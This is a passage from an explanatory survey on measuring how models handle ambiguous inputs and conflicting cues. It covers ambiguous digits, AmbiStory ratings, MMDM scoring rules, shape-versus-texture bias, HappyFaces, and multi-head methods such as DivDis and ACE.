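After human training, the confidence of the network with two hidden layers in an image's label also had a stronger negative correlation with the share of annotators who were unsure (−0.72) than after synthetic training (−0.10). Some of that difference is expected, because Pavlovic and colleagues measured the correlations on the training images, whose human labels already reflected the annotators' doubts.

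The synthetic probabilities in Ambiguous-MNIST are therefore a poor guide to what people see. The test used only 373 images, all generated by one method, so a better generator might match people's judgements more closely. Constructed sets can also have overlapping training and test data. Pavlovic and colleagues found images shared between the two in both constructed sets of digits, and 1,392 exact duplicates among about 12,000 images in their copy of Ambiguous-MNIST.

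### Stories that leave a word's sense open

Writers can build two readings into a text and let other people judge how plausible each one is. For *AmbiStory*, Gehring and Roth (2025) took pairs of word senses from a collection of puns and asked crowd workers to write a sentence that fits both senses. GPT-4o added three sentences of background. Two more workers each wrote an ending meant to favour one of the senses.

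In one story, Alice and Jeremy are running out of home-grown fruit, "so they went out for a date". In one ending they go to a Hawaiian restaurant, and in the other they go to a supermarket because there are no dates to pick. Each story also has a version without an ending.

At least five people rated how plausible a given sense of a word was in a given story, from 1 to 5. The dataset has 19,049 ratings for 1,899 stories. Each rater judged only one sense of a word in a story, so both senses can score highly. For "drooling", most people who rated the sense of letting saliva run gave it a 5, and so did most people who rated the sense of being envious. Unlike label probabilities, the ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total.

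The writers' intentions did not reliably predict what readers understood. Swapping one ending for the other changed a sense's average rating by only 1.18 points, and some endings had almost no effect. If Gehring and Roth had used the intended sense as the answer key, it would have had the same weakness as the synthetic digit labels.

They asked language models for the same rating. An answer counts as correct if it is within one standard deviation or one point of the average human rating, whichever is larger. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 81.6%, compared with 89.2% for people. The human figure is generous because it uses the best-scoring rater from each group.

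This rule is most lenient where people disagree most. If half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, so every possible answer counts as correct. A program that always answers 4 would score 55.8%.

Gehring and Roth also report the rank correlation between a model's ratings and the human averages, which is harder to raise with safe answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answered 2 or 4 about 99% of the time and still reached 66.3% accuracy. Further training on AmbiStory raised its rank correlation from 0.46 to 0.73 but its accuracy only to 69.8%. The test words did not appear in the training stories, so the improvement extended to new words from the same source. AmbiStory is also the benchmark for the SemEval-2026 Task 5 competition.

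### Targets computed from stated rules

Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) published MMDM, a benchmark in which many targets follow from rules or probabilities stated in the question. It has 5,448 questions for "decision models", which give every option a probability in one step, without writing out reasoning. For 633 questions, the target is every valid option, such as every tool that could carry out a request, and for another 703 it is a probability distribution.

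One question describes nine records, eight of which pass all four checks. The ninth lacks a review stamp and fails one check. Someone draws three records at random, and each check earns a point only if all three pass it. The chance of drawing the faulty record is 3/9, so the score is 3 with probability 1/3 and 4 with probability 2/3.

Microsoft Decision-1 gave these scores probabilities of 0.19 and 0.75. Perplexity Decider-V1.2 gave nearly the reverse, 0.65 and 0.33. Neither the wording of the question nor the choice of annotators can explain that error. But the question tests whether a model can work out a stated probability, which is a different skill from noticing that a picture or sentence has two readings.

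### What each scoring rule rewards

Suppose an image could be a 3 or an 8, with recorded probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Four invented models divide their probability among four digits as follows.

| Model | 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 | Top answer is in the set | Whole set ranked first | Brier score (lower is better) | SB-F (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises both | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | 0.003 | 0.90 |
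| Recognises both but favours one | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Recognises one | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Merely unsure | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | Yes | No | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Accepting any label in the set gives all four models full credit, so the score does not separate a model that can identify both labels from one that can identify only one, or even from one that is almost guessing. Multi-label accuracy on ImageNet has the same limit, because it does not show whether the model recognised the other objects.

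MMDM's rule for sets requires every valid option to have a higher probability than every invalid one. With exactly two valid labels, this is the same as top-pair accuracy. The rule tests whether a model ranks all the valid options first, but not whether it gives them sensible probabilities. A model can also pass without indicating how many options are valid.

The Brier score, which measures the distance from the recorded distribution, rewards sensible probabilities. Yet in this example it ranks the merely unsure model above the one that recognises both digits but favours one of them. Shen and colleagues therefore add a score called SB-F for questions with several valid options. With N valid options, an average probability of μ among them and b as the highest probability of any invalid option, it is the product of two parts:

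separation = average over valid options of max(pᵢ − b, 0) / (max(pᵢ, μ) + b)

balance = (Σ pᵢ)² / (N · Σ pᵢ²)

Both sums run over the valid options. Separation is high when each valid option is much more probable than the invalid ones, and balance is 1 when the valid options have equal probabilities. SB-F ranks the four invented models more sensibly, but it assumes that the valid options are all equally valid.

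Real models also rank differently under these rules. Of the 28 models tested on MMDM, WeMM-JEV 27B scored highest both on questions with one right answer (76.0%) and on ranking a complete set first (36.8%). But on the questions with a target distribution, its average Brier score was 0.233, worse than the 0.205 for giving every option the same probability. More than half of the models did worse than that baseline. Jev 1.14.0 had the best Brier score (0.110) but ranked the complete set first on only 22.1% of the set questions.

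The right rule also depends on how far the recorded target can be trusted. In the question about the nine records, the probabilities are exact, so it is fair to penalise a model for missing them. The probabilities in Ambiguous-MNIST often differ from what people see, and a model that matched them would have learned to reproduce the outputs of the networks that labelled the images. For constructed images, it is safer to record only which labels are plausible, have people check that set, and test whether a model ranks every label in it above all the others.

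## Inputs whose candidate labels reveal which rule was learned

If a blended digit could be a 3 or an 8, recording both labels lets researchers check whether a model recognises both, but not how it chooses between them. A test can show more about this choice if each candidate label comes from a different rule. Researchers train a model on data that two rules fit equally well, then give it inputs for which the rules give different labels. Its answers show which rule, if either, it follows.

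*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise either the animal or the background.

### Why a held-out split cannot separate the rules

| Photograph | In the collection? | Label by animal | Label by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
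| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

A held-out split from this collection contains only the first two kinds of photograph. The two rules give the same answer for each of these photographs, so they must get the same score, whatever the test's size or labels.

If a few held-out photographs do break the pattern, the two scores can differ by at most the share of those photographs. With 20 cows on sand among 10,000 test photographs, a classifier that looks only at the background can still score 99.8%.

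The two rules give different labels to photographs of the last two kinds. But if there are two labels, every answer matches one rule or the other, so a model that guesses will seem to follow each rule half the time. With many labels, an answer can match neither rule. HANS, the set of sentence pairs on which a word-overlap shortcut fails, is a two-label test of this kind in which one of the rules is wrong.

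### A cat's shape with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) investigated whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Ordinary photographs can't show which one a network uses, because a photograph of a cat contains both a cat's shape and its fur texture.

They collected 160 pictures of single objects and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 classes such as cat, elephant, clock and bottle. A picture of many bottles side by side served as the texture of a bottle. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, then combined them into 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. The shape and texture classes match in 80 of these images and conflict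 in the other 1,200.

The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either class:

shape bias = (answers matching the shape) / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks, all trained on ImageNet, had shape biases of 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, still often chose the shape.

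Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn either rule, depending on its training data. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but a network trained on both kinds of picture and then on ImageNet alone reached 76.7%.

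Later work has raised shape bias without losing accuracy. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, put the usual shape bias of neural networks at 20% to 40%. They trained networks on pictures that start out blurred, faint and low in colour, roughly as a newborn sees, and gradually become sharper. On a collection of 1.5 million pictures, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 63.0% and a shape bias of 34%. One version of the new training raised accuracy to 65.0% and shape bias to 70%. These two networks would look much alike on an accuracy leaderboard. The version with the strongest early restrictions reached a shape bias of 90%, but there was a trade-off with accuracy.

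Models that can discuss images have a shape bias between those of ordinary image networks and people. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8% when such models chose from a list of classes. Rewording the prompt could move the shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy. Such a model may therefore have no single preference to measure. The models they tested, such as GPT-4V, are several generations old, and today's may score differently.

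### What the shape-bias score hides

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither class. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes.

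Measured shape bias also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues limited ImageNet-trained convolutional networks to the test's own classes, an average of 20% of answers matched the shape and 30% the texture. When the networks could use all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 4% matched the shape, 21% the texture and 75% neither. These averages imply a shape bias of 40% in the first case and 16% in the second, for the same networks and images.

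Many of the textures are also hard for people to recognise. In a study with 88 participants, chance-corrected agreement on the cue-conflict images was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. Someone who can't recognise a texture can do little except answer with the shape, so people's 95.9% rate of shape answers may partly reflect unclear textures.

Kim and colleagues propose testing shape and texture with separate images that people can recognise easily. They score each kind of image by how high the right class ranks among all the model's answers. The texture share of a ResNet-50's score was 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. But testing the cues separately measures how well a network can use each one, and a network that can use both may still classify by texture when they conflict.

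A third rule, relying on local shapes, may also produce the answers that seem to show a preference for texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the texture pictures contain small pieces of outline, such as the necks of bottles, so a network that relies on these would give the texture's class. The style-transfer program also spread the texture over the background, so the texture covered more of the image than the shape did. The people in the original study answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's outline, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

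Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its shapes, or smoothed its surfaces to weaken texture. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| | Shuffled, 3 × 3 grid (%) | Shuffled, 6 × 6 grid (%) | Texture smoothed (%) |
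|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the finer grid broke up local shapes than when smoothing weakened the texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But the two changes were not equally strong, which could explain some of the difference between the columns. In a check on 800 photographs, shuffling on the finer grid left about 18% of the measured shape information, while almost the same smoothing left about 52% of the texture information. Comparing the rows is safer because people and networks saw the same altered photographs, and this comparison shows that better training greatly reduced the dependence on local shape.

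*The Shape of Events* (2026), which trained a network to rely less on colour and texture, takes account of this criticism. It reports that the network's preference shifted towards shape, but does not infer from the cue-conflict score that the network depends less on texture.

A high shape bias also doesn't prove that a network recognises whole shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit only if it names both objects. Since the pieces are identical, local details can't distinguish the two pictures.

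Training on painted textures greatly raised shape bias but barely changed this score. Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy also had very different scores. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels had 76.4% accuracy and solved 23.6% of the pairs, while a SigLIP model, trained on images with text, had 75.0% accuracy and solved 77.8%.

### HappyFaces: an expression and a written word

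Researchers use the cue-conflict test to find out which rule a trained network follows. In HappyFaces, a benchmark that the company Aligned AI published in 2022, each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. The benchmark tests whether a training method can find both rules, one based on the expression and the other on the word.

| Part of the data | Images | Labels available for training |
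|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Smiling with "HAPPY", unsmiling with "SAD" | Yes |
| Unlabelled | Also smiling with "SAD" and unsmiling with "HAPPY" | No |
| Validation | All four combinations | No, used for scoring |

Aligned AI also held back a test set similar to the validation set. The labelled images alone don't show whether the task is to judge the expression or to read the word, so the training method must use the unlabelled images to produce two classifiers, one for each task. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images in which the word and the face conflict. A low mix rate makes this harder because the method has fewer images that distinguish the two rules.

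The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers over the four combinations. If both classify by the word, the one meant to do so is always right, and the one meant to classify by the expression is right half the time. The score is then 0.75 even though the method has found only one rule, so only scores above 0.75 are informative.

The benchmark also depends on competitors not using what they know about the rules. Anyone who knows that the word and the face are the two features can crop the images and train a separate classifier on each part. That would be sensible in a product, but it wouldn't show whether the method can discover rules by itself.

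A later competition on the same idea, EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), used young and old faces with the word "young" or "old" written on them. The word always matched the face in the 20,000 labelled images, but only half the time in the roughly 70,000 unlabelled ones. Here the organisers did choose the right rule, since they scored classifiers on how accurately they judged age in the unlabelled images. A classifier that only reads the word would score 50%. DivDis, Lee and colleagues' method, scored 64% after training on part of the data. It scored 97% on an easier version that used hair colour instead of age.

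Other evidence suggests that written words easily dominate other features. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models including CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Qwen2-VL on words printed in conflicting colours, such as "red" in blue ink. The models overwhelmingly followed the word, as people tend to do. With more realistic pictures, such as a green stop sign, CLIP sometimes followed the colour, depending on which feature stood out more. The feature a model follows in a set of conflicting images may therefore depend on how large or bright the creators made each one.

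### Two multiplication tables that partly agree

It is not always clear what counts as texture or shape in a picture, but in mathematics researchers can define both rules exactly. One experiment used groups, which are sets with a table that gives the result of combining any two elements. The researchers trained small networks only on the entries that two groups' tables share.

In an invented example, two rules each combine a pair of numbers from 0 to 3. The first rule adds them, starting again from 0 after 3. The second writes both numbers in binary and adds them without carrying. Where the rules disagree, the table gives the first rule's answer and then the second's.

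| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 or 0 | 3 | 0 or 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 2 or 0 |

Twelve of the 16 entries fit both rules, so a network trained only on those can fill in the other four according to either rule or in some other way.

The real tables were larger. The group S5 consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and its table matches that of A5 × Z2, another group with 120 elements, on 55% of the entries. The table for S4, the 24 ways to reorder four objects, matches that of A4 × Z2 on 58%. The researchers trained many networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

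| Groups | Networks | Completed the first table (%) | Completed the second table (%) | Completed neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5 × Z2 | 100 | about 4 | about 6 | about 90 |
| S4 and A4 × Z2 | 10,000 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 93 |

With 100 networks, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be due to chance. The preference for S4 is clear, since networks completed its table 13 times as often as the other table.

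The outcome varied for other pairs of groups. In one pair, the order of the two elements matters in only one table, and networks completed only the other table. For another pair, they never completed either table. The researchers suspect this was because some answers were more common among the shared entries than in the full tables.

This experiment also included an ordinary held-out test, in which networks trained on a random 60% of the entries shared by S5 and A5 × Z2 always got the other 40% right. But only some of these networks completed either full table.

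The networks that completed neither table gave varied answers, which were generally not a simple mixture of the two rules. Some of these networks had settled on fixed answers and scored low on a measure of complexity, so they may have learned an unidentified third rule. Networks that completed the S4 table also tended to have small weights and low complexity. But many networks that completed neither table did too, so simplicity did not reliably predict which rule a network would learn.

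A network can also lose a rule while its accuracy on the training data stays the same. The researchers trained networks until they got the whole S5 table right, then continued training them on only the shared entries. About 7% of these networks then got some of the other S5 entries wrong, but still got every shared entry right.

### Word order against grammatical structure

McCoy, Frank and Linzen, and separately Warstadt and colleagues, used sentence tasks to test which of several competing rules a learner had adopted. For example, English speakers turn "The dog will bark" into a question by moving "will" to the front. A learner who sees only short sentences like this could conclude either that the first auxiliary verb moves or that the auxiliary of the main clause moves.

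The two rules turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into different questions. The rule based on word order moves "can" and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The rule based on grammatical structure moves "will" and gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?" English follows the second rule, so only one answer is right here, unlike in the cue-conflict test.

*Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* used a simpler conflict, between a rule that counts symbols and a rule that depends on how they nest. For example, "(())" and "())(" both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only the first nests correctly. LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the nesting rule. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the training settings and the random seed.

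As in the group experiment, one trained network is weak evidence about its architecture. A study of a single transformer may find that it learned the nesting rule, and a repeat with another seed may find that it learned the counting rule.

### Training several classifiers at once

If the training data fit two rules, a method can learn both and let a person choose. DivDis does this by giving one network several output layers, or heads, each of which acts as a classifier. It needs labelled images on which the rules agree and unlabelled images on which they sometimes don't:

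1. It trains every head to classify the labelled images correctly.
2. At the same time, it trains the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images, so that one head's answer tells as little as possible about another's.
3. A person labels a few images on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the head that gets most of them right.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, in which every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every labelled landbird over land. They scored each classifier by its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%. Two networks trained separately scored only 36.0%, even when the researchers used labels to choose the better one, so ordinary training tends to produce the same rule twice.

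In another test, each image combined a digit with a photograph, and the labelled images always paired 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. When the digits and vehicles were mixed freely, DivDis correctly classified over 75% of the images by vehicle, while the older methods did no better than guessing. One labelled image was enough to identify the better head.

The method can also work without rules researchers define beforehand. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis detected tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative in the study.

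Asking for independent answers assumes a particular mix of unlabelled images. Suppose smiling and unsmiling faces are equally common, and so are the two words. If the word and the expression conflict in half the images, correct classifiers for the two rules give independent answers. If they conflict in only 10%, the same classifiers agree 90% of the time, and DivDis penalises them for agreeing.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this problem by making the heads disagree on only some of the images. The user sets a minimum mix rate, such as 10%. ACE then finds the images on which the heads already disagree most, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. It doesn't penalise the heads for agreeing on the rest. The method's guarantee holds if the true mix rate is at least this minimum.

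The table shows results on the original Waterbirds data, in which a few labelled birds appear against the "wrong" background. The figures after ± show the variation between training runs.

| Method | Bird accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) | Bird accuracy, hardest combination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 72.9 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
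| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 74.0 ± 3.6 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 90.7 ± 1.1 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |

ACE with a minimum of 50% learned the background rule much better than DivDis, but its lead on the hardest combination was small compared with the variation between runs. The choice of minimum also matters a lot, since ACE with 10% was not reliably better than ordinary training on that combination.

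Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the minimum until validation loss rises noticeably. This gave a strong signal on artificial image sets and a moderate one on real photographs, but they chose the exact threshold knowing the true mix rate. They also used test labels to match each head to the bird or the background, and a user would have to supply a few labels of their own instead.

Neither method guarantees that the heads learn the rules a person has in mind. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can classify all the labelled images correctly and still disagree because of unrelated features.

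### Do conflicting inputs measure generalisation better than accuracy?

Tests with conflicting inputs can reveal differences that held-out accuracy misses, such as the gap in shape bias between Lu and colleagues' two networks. But these tests alone don't show which model generalises better, because an input such as a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so neither rule has to be the right one.

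Shape is not always the better feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and that networks for medical images often depended on colour. Using the cue-conflict images, Kim and colleagues found that the direction of the link between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy depends on how the networks differ. Networks with less shape bias were more accurate when only the training varied, but less accurate when only the architecture varied.

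If someone does decide which rule is right, the share of conflicting inputs on which a model follows it is ordinary single-label accuracy on a new source. How much that accuracy matters depends on how often such inputs occur in use. If they make up a share r of future inputs, then

accuracy in use = (1 − r) · accuracy where the rules agree + r · accuracy where they conflict

Suppose one classifier recognises the animal and correctly labels 95% of ordinary photographs and 90% of conflicting ones. Another relies on the background and correctly labels 98% and 10%. The second is more accurate overall if fewer than about 3.6% of future photographs are conflicting. A farmer whose cows never leave the grass would therefore do better with the second, but a company selling the classifier around the world should choose the first.

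Researchers also have to suspect a rule before they can build inputs that test for it, as Larson and Leach did with the litigation codes on scanned documents. DivDis and ACE reduce this need, but they can separate only rules that disagree on the unlabelled images they receive. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, neither method can separate the cow from the grass.
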